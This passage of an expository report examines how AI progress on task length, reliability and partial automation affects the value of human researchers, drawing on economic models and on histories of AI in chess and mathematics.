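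Retrying a task helps less than one might expect, because attempts at the same task are not independent. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50% chance per attempt on the tasks it sometimes solved, three attempts would produce at least one success on 62.5% of all the tasks, compared with 87.5% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance. Somebody would still have to recognise which attempt was right.

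### How much reliability the work requires

A 50% success rate is enough for some work but useless for other work. If the failure rate is constant, the horizon at success rate q is ln q / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. The table applies this formula to an AI whose 50% horizon is 12 hours. The last column shows the delay between reaching a given task length at 50% success and reaching it at each listed rate, assuming horizons double every four months.

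| Required success | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 12 hours | none |
| 80% | 32% | 3.9 hours | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 15% | 1.8 hours | 11 months |
| 99% | 1.4% | 10 minutes | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 1 minute | 3 years |

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% one instead of a third. According to METR (2026), part of the gap comes from how it fits its curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the whole fitted curve shallower. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

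The figures for 99% are much less certain. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as the one from the logistic curve. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

How reliable an AI must be depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose an analysis would take a researcher eight hours, and delegating it to an AI and checking the result takes one. If any failure is obvious, the researcher loses only that hour before doing the analysis by hand, so using the AI saves time on average once it succeeds more than one time in eight. If failures go unnoticed and each one later wastes 70 hours, using the AI saves time only when it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the AI's failure rate is constant throughout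 a task and its horizon doubles every four months, it would reach the second threshold about 17 months after the first. Two laboratories with the same AI and the same kind of analysis could therefore start delegating that work more than a year apart if failures are obvious in one and go unnoticed in the other.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

An earlier dispute involved the same arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as adding large numbers, on which small models did little better than guessing and models above a certain size did far better. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

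Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required the answer to match the correct text exactly. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, it gets a ten-digit answer exactly right with probability p¹⁰, so a smooth improvement in p produces a sharp rise in the exact-match score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, the jump became a gradual rise. They also made jumps appear in image models by choosing harsher scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching could disguise gradual gains.

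This explains some of the jumps, but they can still matter. If the real task is all-or-nothing, exact matching measures what the user cares about. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a simulation with a sign error may be worse than none. For such work, AI does become useful suddenly. Partial credit still helps forecasters because it rises before the success rate does, which gives some warning. But a draft literature review with one bad paragraph may be nearly as useful as a perfect one, so partial credit is also the better measure of usefulness for that kind of work.

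### A rising tide in ordinary text work

Mertens and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI progress across ordinary jobs looks like a crashing wave or a rising tide. In a crashing wave, AI goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on one narrow set of tasks after another. In a rising tide, success improves gradually on tasks of all lengths at once. On a graph of success against task length, as models improve, a crashing wave is a steep curve that moves to the right, and a rising tide is a nearly flat line that moves up.

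The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, with all the necessary information in the prompt. The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and recruited American workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation to grade the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that the answer was usable without edits. The researchers did not tell the workers that the answers came from AI. The workers made 60,845 evaluations, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. In half of the evaluations, they estimated that the work would take a person at least 2.75 hours.

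Task length made little difference to success. For each tenfold increase in length, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fell by 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on METR's data, they fell by 1.08. The table compares what these two slopes and the half-life model imply for AI models that succeed on 63% of one-hour tasks, the average in the survey.

| Task length | Survey slope | Slope from METR's data | Constant failure rate |
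|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% | 1% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% | almost 0% |

The success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve, and the pace was similar for short and long tasks. If the trend continues, models will succeed on most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030, or 78–91% of the time if the answer has to be better than an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues consider these figures an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. The projection also depends on the shape of the curve at success rates well above the 44–67% range where most of their data lie.

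The same study estimates that the 50% horizon doubles every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's trend. The doubling time is so short because the slope relating success to task length is flat. In the fit for leading models, a year of progress raises the log-odds of success by 0.41, while making a task ten times longer lowers them by 0.31. A year of progress therefore offsets a roughly 22-fold increase in length, even though it changes the success rate on any one task only modestly. At that pace, AI would take nearly 11 years to go from 10% to 90% success on a given task. If horizons doubled every four months and the 80% horizon were a fifth of the 50% one, as in METR's 2025 results, the same increase would take about two and a half years. A short doubling time is therefore weak evidence of how suddenly AI will take over a task unless the slope is also known.

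### Why the slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the difference in slopes. Leaving out the shortest tasks in METR's suite, some of which take only seconds, changed its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers' estimates of how long tasks take are surely noisy, which flattens the slope, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Combining many models could also hide steep individual curves, but the curves for single models were mostly flat too.

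They suggest that the type of task matters more. METR's tasks are mainly technical, with fairly definite answers, while the survey covers work ranging from management to social work. But subject matter alone cannot be the reason, because the survey's slope for computing and mathematical jobs was −0.29, almost the same as for all jobs.

The form of the tasks is a better explanation. The examples were limited to about 150 words and the answers to 700, whether workers thought the task would take half an hour or 25 hours. A longer task may therefore have required more knowledge or thought without adding many more steps where the model could fail. In METR's suite, a longer task usually means more code to write, run and fix. Mertens and colleagues interpret the slope in a similar way. In their model, it is steeper when longer tasks involve more steps that depend on each other.

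Grading errors could also flatten the curve. Suppose true success falls from 95% on short tasks to 20% on long ones, and graders accept 75% of good answers and 45% of bad ones. Measured success would then fall only from 74% to 51%. Careless grading is probably not the main problem, because workers who passed every attention check produced the same slope as those who failed one. But even a careful expert reading a plan or a piece of code can miss a fault that would appear as soon as somebody used it. METR's automatic tests catch many such faults. However, AI companies can train models on anything a computer can grade, so success on such tasks tends to overstate success on real work (METR, 2026).

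The definition of success seems to matter less, at least within the survey. Requiring a score of 9 instead of 7 lowered success rates but made the slope slightly flatter. But all these scores are judgements of text, so they cannot show how steep the curve would be if success meant that the work worked when used. Researchers could find out by having experts judge answers to a set of long tasks, then running the same answers to see whether they work.

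### From text tasks to research

The survey includes 3,750 evaluations from jobs in the life, physical and social sciences. Models succeeded on 55% of them, with a slope of −0.24. This is reasonable evidence of a rising tide in research tasks that begin with a complete brief and end with a short text, such as explaining a method or drafting a protocol. It is much weaker evidence about work in which a scientist opens data files, runs an experiment and changes course after seeing the results, because the survey left out such tasks. Naam also reports much shorter horizons for real work inside AI companies, which is another reason for caution.

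Steady gains on separate tasks can also produce fairly sudden gains on whole projects. Suppose a study has ten parts, all of which must be right, and nobody checks them along the way. An AI that succeeds on each part 60% of the time completes the study 0.6% of the time. At 70% per part it still completes only 3% of studies, but at 88% it completes 28%, and at 97% it completes 74%. Mertens and colleagues project per-task success rates of 88% to 97% for 2030. Until then, a researcher can stop errors from compounding by checking each part and redoing the bad ones, which at 70% success means redoing three parts out of ten.

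## When partial automation raises the value of researchers and when it replaces them

If an AI does seven of a study's ten tasks correctly, a researcher still has to do the other three, and how long the study takes depends mostly on those three. Each task the AI takes over can therefore make the researcher's time more valuable, until the AI does all ten.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Then

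total speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The denominator is the new working time as a share of the old. It is the sum of 1 − f, for the work AI doesn't affect, and f/s, for the work it speeds up. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
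| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | unlimited |

The last column counts only human time, so the speedup is also the number of studies a researcher can finish in the time one used to take. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the original work every year. Each researcher then finishes twice as many studies as before after five years, five times as many after eight, and ten times as many after nine. After ten years the laboratory needs no researchers. AI takes over the same amount of work each year, but by the last few years it is a large share of what people still do.

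As long as somebody wants the extra studies, an hour of a researcher's time is worth most just before AI makes it unnecessary. But demand for studies can stop growing earlier. The imaginary laboratory at the start of this report ran out of ideas worth testing at 250 projects, so its demand for researchers peaked when AI did half the work. If AI works only ten times as fast as people, a laboratory also gains little speed by removing the last person, although it saves a salary. Going from 99% to 100% automation raises the total speedup only from 9.2 to 10 times.

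### How far one kind of work can make up for another

A laboratory short of experiments can sometimes get by with more simulation. The constant-elasticity (CES) production function has a number for how well this works:

Y = (a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, X is the amount of work on the tasks AI does, H is the amount on the tasks people do, and a is the weight of the AI tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

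If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X grows, leaving only the human term, which limits output. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so X^ρ and output both grow without limit. If σ is exactly 1, the function becomes X^a × H^(1−a), which also has no ceiling. The table shows output when both kinds of work have equal weight and H stays at 1.

| Elasticity σ | X = 1 | X = 10 | X = 100 | X unlimited |
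|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |

The row for 0.5 has the same values as the bottleneck formula with f at 50%, because both are harmonic means.

In this formula, researchers can gain from a higher X whether σ is below or above 1. Suppose X rises from 1 to 100 and each kind of work is paid what it adds to output. Human work then earns 99% of the income if σ is 0.5, and only 9% if σ is 2. Yet one more hour of human work adds about four times as much as it did at X = 1 if σ is 0.5, and five and a half times as much if σ is 2. Researchers lose when AI starts doing the tasks that make up H. Most models of automation assume that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task, so the cheaper one does it.

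### Weak links and slow change

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a function of this kind to argue that AI will speed up economic growth only slowly. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. They base this low value partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which almost always find elasticities below 1. They also point out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If more computing could easily make up for a shortage of other things, that share should have risen.

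Weak links limit how much even extreme automation can raise output. Cognitive work that AI might take over earns roughly a third of national income. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines did all of this work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by only 18% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, or 50% if it is 0.5.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a different Jones, applies the same idea to research. Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending, and he mostly uses an elasticity equivalent to σ = 0.5. If that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. This is well above the 50% gain that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for the same share and the same elasticity, because Benjamin Jones lets the laboratory move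 the money it saves into the remaining tasks. If s is the share that becomes infinitely productive, the gain is

without moving resources: (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

with moving resources: (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, treats how quickly workers move to unautomated tasks as one of the two main factors that determine how much those tasks hold back growth. This means a laboratory will gain much more from automated coding if its programmers can become good experimenters.

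Benjamin Jones finds that the breadth of automation matters more than how good the AI is. Even infinitely productive machines would speed up research at most fourfold if they took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, and at most 225-fold if they took over 90%. A tenfold speedup would require them to take over about half of those tasks, however intelligent they are. Jones bases his elasticity partly on estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields, but those estimates come from differences between the people on a team, so they may not apply to AI.

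Long-run growth therefore depends on whether machines ever take over the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If machines improve at the rate seen across American business, growth is about 2.5% a year in 2075, and the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. After that they diverge. Full automation makes growth explode, while a permanent human share of 3% eventually limits growth to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

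These simulations rest on a shaky estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research how much of the economy's work machines had taken over, and they call this measurement "heroic". In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario the piece attributes to Jones. The two can agree on the formula and still disagree about when the last weak links will be automated. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that computers invert matrices at great speed but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI learned to make those choices well, his model would predict faster progress too.

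Researchers could also be replaced while the economy is still growing slowly. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. These weak links could keep growth slow even after laboratories stop hiring human researchers.

### People who do the remaining tasks better

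Unlike the bottleneck formula, *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) takes into account that people with fewer tasks can do each one better. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the paper's model, output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do.

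In a simple example with invented numbers, a study has three tasks, and its value is the product of their qualities. The quality of each task the researcher does equals the share of the researcher's time spent on it. A researcher working alone spends a third of the time on each, so the study is worth 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.037. If a machine takes over one task at quality 0.3, the researcher can spend half the time on each of the other two. The study's value then roughly doubles to 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.075, even though the machine does its task slightly worse than the researcher did.

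Adoption can also come in jumps. Suppose the machines reach quality 0.5 and each costs 0.1. With one machine, the study is worth 0.125 minus 0.1, or 0.025, which is less than the researcher produces alone. With two machines, it is worth 0.25 minus 0.2, or 0.05, which is more. As machine quality improves smoothly, the laboratory therefore goes straight from buying none to buying two, at a quality of about 0.49.

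The last task is much harder to automate, because the researcher now spends all their time on it. Ignoring salaries and the cost of machines, a machine would need a quality above 1 to do it better. The researcher's pay can also rise, because the value of a study that machines have greatly improved now depends on that one person's work. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common indices of job exposure overstate how many people AI will displace, because they add up the risk to each task separately.

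In this model, however, people keep the last task only while their full attention lets them do it better than the machine. Extra time improves some kinds of work more than others. A scientist with ten times as long to choose a research question, for example, may not choose a much better one.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that jumps in automation can also come from the order of tasks in a workflow. Automating one step is more worthwhile if AI can do the neighbouring steps too. Once AI is good enough to make longer chains worthwhile, a firm can automate a whole chain at once. A laboratory might go years without using AI for data analysis, even as the AI improves, then hand over cleaning, analysis and plotting together.

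### Gradual replacement and sudden replacement

In all these models, a manager decides task by task what to give to AI. But human researchers may also be replaced when their laboratory loses out to a rival that has none. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, works out when each kind of replacement happens.

In one model, a firm's output depends on competence, which determines how much a firm of a given size produces, and coordination, which determines how well its output holds up as it grows. In the main example, coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills. A coder alone scores 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and scores 5. An AI with a skill of 4 at both would score 4, which is higher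 than any of these people working alone but lower than the team. Benchmarks that compare an AI with individual experts can therefore overstate how close it is to replacing a research group.

Whether replacement is gradual or sudden depends on how productive firms are when they mix people and AI. Imas and colleagues plot the best achievable output per worker, counting each copy of the AI as a worker, against the human share of the workforce. If the curve is concave (bulging upwards), a mixed firm produces more per worker than the weighted average of an all-human firm and an all-AI one. Firms then mix people and AI, and gradually reduce the human share as the AI improves. If the curve is convex (sagging), a mixed firm produces less than that average. People and AI then work in separate firms, and the human firms survive until AI firms become cheaper.

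In this example with made-up numbers, people and AI cost the same, an all-human laboratory produces 10 units per worker, and the output of an all-AI laboratory rises over time. A laboratory that is half human and half AI produces either 3 units more or 3 units less than the average of the two. For a human share λ, the gain or loss from mixing is 12 × λ × (1 − λ). The table shows the human share that produces the most.

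| Output per worker of an all-AI laboratory | Human share if mixing helps | Human share if mixing hurts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 9 | 54% | 100% |
| 11 | 46% | 0% |
| 16 | 25% | 0% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% |

If mixing people and AI helps, people still make up a quarter of the staff once the AI is 60% more productive than they are. But a small improvement in the AI's productivity, from 9 to 11, is enough to replace all of them if mixing hurts.

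Mixing people and AI tends to help when they have different strengths, because each covers the other's weaknesses, and to hurt when one side is both more competent and better at coordinating, because adding the other lowers both competence and coordination. In one simulation by Imas and colleagues, the number of human specialists in a mixed firm falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero as AI skills rise from 3 to 3.4. In another, AI skills stay at 4 while AI coordination improves, and employment drops from twelve specialists to none near a single threshold.

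The curve can also change from concave to convex as AI gets better at coordinating. Employment would then fall slowly before suddenly collapsing, so a steady decline in hiring would be no evidence that it will stay steady.

Falling pay might be an early sign that AI will replace researchers. In the separate-firms case, once AI firms are active, the human wage is proportional to a human firm's output divided by an AI firm's output. The wage falls gradually as AI improves, but everyone keeps their job until the wage reaches what they could earn elsewhere. So falling pay while all researchers are still employed would be more worrying than either the pay or the employment figure alone.

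These results describe a theoretical economy. Multi-agent AI systems still coordinate badly, and Imas and colleagues cite a study in which they failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Sudden displacement also depends on competition. An AI company or a drug firm can lose its customers to a cheaper rival, but a university department with a secure budget could keep its researchers long after an all-AI laboratory became cheaper. Imas and colleagues do not reserve any task for people, so people in their model keep their jobs only where their skills, pay or coordination make them worth hiring.

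### Computing power as a limit on AI labour

An AI company that can automate a task still needs computing power to run the AI. This limit is central to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share α of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work the AI does per unit of computing power. Efficiency and the amount of computing power together determine the supply of AI labour, X, measured in researcher-equivalents.

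With L researchers and an elasticity of 0.5 (Tadepalli's central value is 0.61), his formula for total research R simplifies to

1/R = α²/X + (1 − α)²/L

This holds as long as researchers work only on tasks that AI cannot do. R can never exceed L + X. Once R reaches that limit, automating more tasks only spreads the same computing power more thinly, and people go back to doing some tasks that AI could do. The table applies the formula to a company with 100 researchers and 3,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labour. The last column shows how much research one more researcher would add.

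| Share of tasks AI can do | Total research | Added by one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 387 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 1,630 | 10.6 |
| 90% | 2,703 | 7.3 |
| 95% | 3,069 | 2.4 |
| 97% or more | 3,100 | 1.0 |

As automation rises to 80%, an additional researcher becomes more than ten times as valuable, but nearly all of that gain is lost by 97%. At the start, AI labour is plentiful and human labour is the bottleneck. By the end, people have so few tasks left that 100 researchers can easily cover them, and computing power is the bottleneck. Adding a researcher then helps no more than adding one researcher-equivalent of AI, so researchers' pay would tend towards the cost of running that AI. With more AI labour, the peak in a researcher's value is higher and comes at a higher level of automation. With 30,000 researcher-equivalents, the peak would be nearly eight times as high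 and come at about 94% automation.

Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths in its suite, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still required people. At one doubling every 131 days, AI would go from automating half of the tasks to 97% in about 13 months. The same change would take nearly three years with the lowest value he considers for the shape of that distribution. Both figures assume that 50% success on mostly software tasks is enough, but they show how researchers' value to a company could rise for a long period, peak, and then decline over a much shorter one.

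In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model a slower final stage, in which the economy automates tasks by accumulating data. They prove that when tasks are complements, machines take over all tasks in the limit, but the human share of tasks falls as a power law in time. Suppose that share starts at 50% and first halves after a year. If it keeps halving every year, it reaches 3% after four years. Under a simple power law in which each halving takes twice as long as the one before, reaching 3% takes 15 years. The pace of the final stage depends on whether the same general improvements that automated earlier tasks also automate the last ones, as Tadepalli assumes, or whether the last tasks need data that take ever longer to collect.

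Tadepalli's human-only share also never reaches zero, so his model cannot describe full automation. It leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and it treats AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient. He mainly asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with fixed computing power and staff, and it does so in 49% of his simulations.

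### Judgement, experiments and saturation

The strongest case that researchers will remain valuable concerns work with little data. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing a solution and testing it. AI helps most where there is plenty of data, as in much of biology. They expect people to keep an advantage where data are sparse and a scientist must guess at causes, draw analogies or weigh conflicting aims. If they are right, AI that searches millions of candidate molecules makes it more valuable to know which disease mechanism to target.

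Some evidence supports this, including METR's finding that none of the AI evaluations designed by recent models were useful. But Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that judgement will stay human for roughly the next ten years, and they do not rule out AI acquiring it later. Sparse data are also less of an obstacle where AI can create its own practice problems and check the answers, as it can in chess and much of mathematics.

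Physical experiments are a more persistent limit on progress, because faster thinking by an AI does not improve telescopes, particle accelerators or laboratory buildings. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely productive at half of the tasks that machines and other non-labour inputs now do, research would go only 1.44 times as fast. He expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software than in drug development or particle physics.

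But a bottleneck in research may not require a researcher. If waiting for cells to grow takes a tenth of a study's time, AI can make the study at most ten times as fast, but nobody needs to pay a scientist to wait. Laboratories would compete for incubators, which would benefit the incubators' owners. Slow experiments protect researchers from being replaced only if people remain the best at planning, running or interpreting them.

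*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, applies a similar argument to the whole economy. It divides production into an intelligence sector and a physical sector and combines them with a CES function. If the two sectors are complements, the gains from adding more intelligence level off, however fast AI improves, because intelligence can achieve only so much without more machines and workers to carry out the plans.

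AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment, so firms automate intelligence tasks first and people move into physical work. In the paper's baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as automation spreads. The fall is steeper when physical work and intelligence are easier to substitute for each other. Saturation can thus keep people employed, though not necessarily in research. A chemist who stops planning reactions and starts running them for an AI might earn more for some years, in a job closer to a technician's.

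## What happened in chess, mathematics and laboratory science

In formal models, a long partnership between humans and machines can end quickly, but we can't tell from the models how often this happens. Chess has gone through the whole sequence, from programs that could barely beat a master to programs that no master can help. Mathematics seems to be in the middle of it, and laboratory biology is closer to the beginning.

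### Chess

In 1976 Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong player, wrote that a program could win a game against a master only if the master made a once-in-a-year blunder, perhaps while drunk and playing 50 games at once. Lichess' *Computer chess* says programs began beating highly skilled players soon afterwards. In 1978 Chess 4.7 lost a match to David Levy but won one of the six games, the first computer victory over a master at tournament level. A machine first beat the world champion in a match 19 years later, in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½.

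For some years after that, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. In freestyle chess, players could use any help they liked. Two amateurs with three computers won a large freestyle tournament in 2005, beating teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated 2500 or more, so they can hardly have won by knowing more about chess. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human's usual job in these teams was to decide which program to follow when the programs disagreed.

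It is harder to say when people stopped being useful. The same sponsors held eight of these tournaments from 2005 to 2008, and *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares their games with games between unaided computers. The teams generally did better in those years. In 2014, Anson Williams and his helpers won a two-month event against 29 other entrants by one point (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*). This is weaker evidence that people helped, because everyone could use unlimited resources and the winners may have had better hardware or settings. In February 2024, Marginal Revolution reported that engines had for years been too strong for a human partner to make sense. Choosing between engines had become worthwhile again because the best ones worked on quite different principles, but a program now made the choice.

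The engine Stockfish has a rating of about 3653, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human in history, peaked at 2882. In the Elo rating system, a player who is D points behind expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. For a gap of 771 points this is about 0.012, or a little over one point in 100 games. Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so the comparison is rough, but a person who overrules a player this strong will nearly always make the move worse. The engines built this lead over almost three decades, at an average of less than 30 points a year. People's contribution disappeared without any need for a sudden jump in the engines' strength.

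Professional chess survived after engines replaced people as the source of the best moves. When Carlsen won the world championship match in London in 2018, engines were playing their own continuous series of online tournaments, according to The New Atlantis. Players may not consult engines during a game, but they prepare with them. Masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with an engine, according to TechSpot. Spectators still wanted to watch people play, but most research has no such audience. Patients, for example, want drugs that work and don't much mind who or what discovered them.

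### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics changed much faster. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later several models solved five of that year's six, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls the tipping point. These results did not show that AI could do research, though, because Olympiad problems have known answers.

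On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes it as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. A colleague, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem, and several independent mathematicians verified the answer, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down in a singularity. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, reports that 10,000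 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the solution. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Kakaes's reporting that a month later the company released several hundred results at once, most of them from a single prompt.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is roughly the claim that the number of primes up to n never differs from its expected value by much more than the square root of n. Equivalently, all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. In August 2026 Claude raised the percentage of these zeros that mathematicians could prove were on the line. It tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other Claude agents vet its approaches, while the people in charge offered little more than encouragement, according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*. The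 number theorist James Maynard said at the time that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to a proof of the hypothesis.

He may have been right about those approaches, but on 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and by his own account he led Claude to the right analogy with a simpler problem before it far outpaced him. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group with strong forecasting records had given AI a 10% chance of solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

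Four days later OpenAI settled two long-standing problems in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under linear constraints. The constraints enclose a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and the widely used simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a fairly short walk always exists, with a length bounded by a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. It also found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning an efficient one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

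Kalai led online collaborations on the Hirsch problem in 2010 and on the sunflower conjecture, a question about families of sets, in 2015 and 2016. OpenAI's batch resolved both. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), Kalai writes that he is especially happy about Hirsch. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls the results the end of an era. She expects the Hirsch result to have little practical effect, because real software doesn't follow the idealised walk.

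On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary geometric space) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. An internal Claude model found the counterexample, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the proof through three separate checking programs, and it passed all of them.

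### What is left for mathematicians

People chose all of these problems, most of them decades ago. They also guided some of the solutions, and the amount of guidance doesn't fall steadily as the models improve. The Riemann hypothesis took months of guidance from an expert, a month after AI had solved hundreds of lesser problems, mostly from single prompts. OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do for the Hirsch result or how much people guided it, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026).

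It is also unclear whether the Riemann proof needed an expert. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) credits Alpöge with unusual success at getting new theorems out of AI, but cannot tell how much of it comes from Alpöge's skill and how much from better models and more computing power. If it is mostly skill, AI has made mathematicians like Alpöge more valuable, but if it is mostly access to those models and computing power, the next model may do as well with someone else or without any human help.

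Computers have taken over much of the checking. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, instead of as a readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The essential human contribution came from experts, who had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis to make sure the computer would check the right theorem. Volunteers compiled the code, and programs confirmed that it proved that exact statement.

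AI can also help check proofs written by people. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, people using AI models had told Vakil about problems in the draft.

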